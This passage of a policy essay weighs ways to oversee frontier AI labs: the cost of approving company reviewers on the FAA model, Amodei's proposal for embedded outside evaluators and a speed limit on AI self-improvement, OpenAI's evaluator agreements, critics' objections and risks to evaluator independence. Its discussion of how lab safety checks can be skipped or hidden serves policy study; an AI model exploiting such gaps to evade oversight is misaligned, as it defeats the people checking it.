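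Approving companies' reviewers would cost the government far less than replacing them with its own staff. Suppose twelve companies each have 20 reviewers and an official spends two days checking each person's qualifications and conflicts. That takes 480 working days, or about a year's work for two officials. In contrast, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, estimated in 2019 that taking back all the agency's delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

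The aviation model also depends on detailed technical standards that delegated employees use to determine what a design must withstand. Without similar standards for AI, an approved reviewer would have more protection when refusing approval but little official guidance for deciding when a refusal is warranted.

### Amodei's evaluators inside the labs

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give a team of embedded outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

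*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. The other four are compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and a rule tying progress in capabilities to progress in safety. Amodei argues that a federal law should let states set stricter rules and that complying with it should not shield companies from lawsuits.

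Under the proposed speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Sixty days is about 43 business days, roughly twice the European code's example. Anthropic plans to try 14 days, or ten business days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training for its next top model by at least six weeks. Dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others are due to follow. If some of them join the review teams, they would reduce overload more than any evaluator could.

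An embedded evaluator does not depend on the vice-president for a promotion, and could notice an overloaded review team long before a yearly auditor would. But evaluators also take up reviewers' time by asking for data and explanations. And if they are there to check the reviewers' work, they can't also replace the missing reviewers.

OpenAI made a similar promise and in November signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the terms fall short of employee-like access. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, or two person-years of work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave confidential evidence out of its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally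 confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. So if an overloaded reviewer told Apollo about a skipped test, the public might not hear of it, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Other critics doubt Anthropic's commitment or think the plan is too weak. Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI liked much of the November essay but told readers to judge Anthropic by its lobbying, since the only federal bill it had supported was the October draft that would have limited the government's power to block models. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thought the proposed waiting periods were too short. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argued that nobody can yet reliably judge how dangerous a model might become, so official approval could make risky development look safe.

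Bullock's criticism gives a reason to read any bill closely, but a good rule would still work even if its sponsor had mixed motives. Westover and Sheffield's objection is harder to answer. It applies to internal reviewers too, because more time and independence cannot make up for tests that do not measure the danger.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to the September essay on different grounds, asking whether an industry should police itself when the company proposing the rules is winning the race. Amodei partly concedes the point in the November essay, calling for legislation and rejecting self-regulation as a complete solution.

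Evaluators who spend years inside a company could also lose their independence, much as Boeing's delegated employees found it hard to act for the FAA. The EU's AI Office will hold a workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* raises the possibility of rotating evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods. If evaluators could not join a company for a year after evaluating it, for example, they would have less reason to please a future employer, but the job would also be less attractive to the few people qualified to do it.
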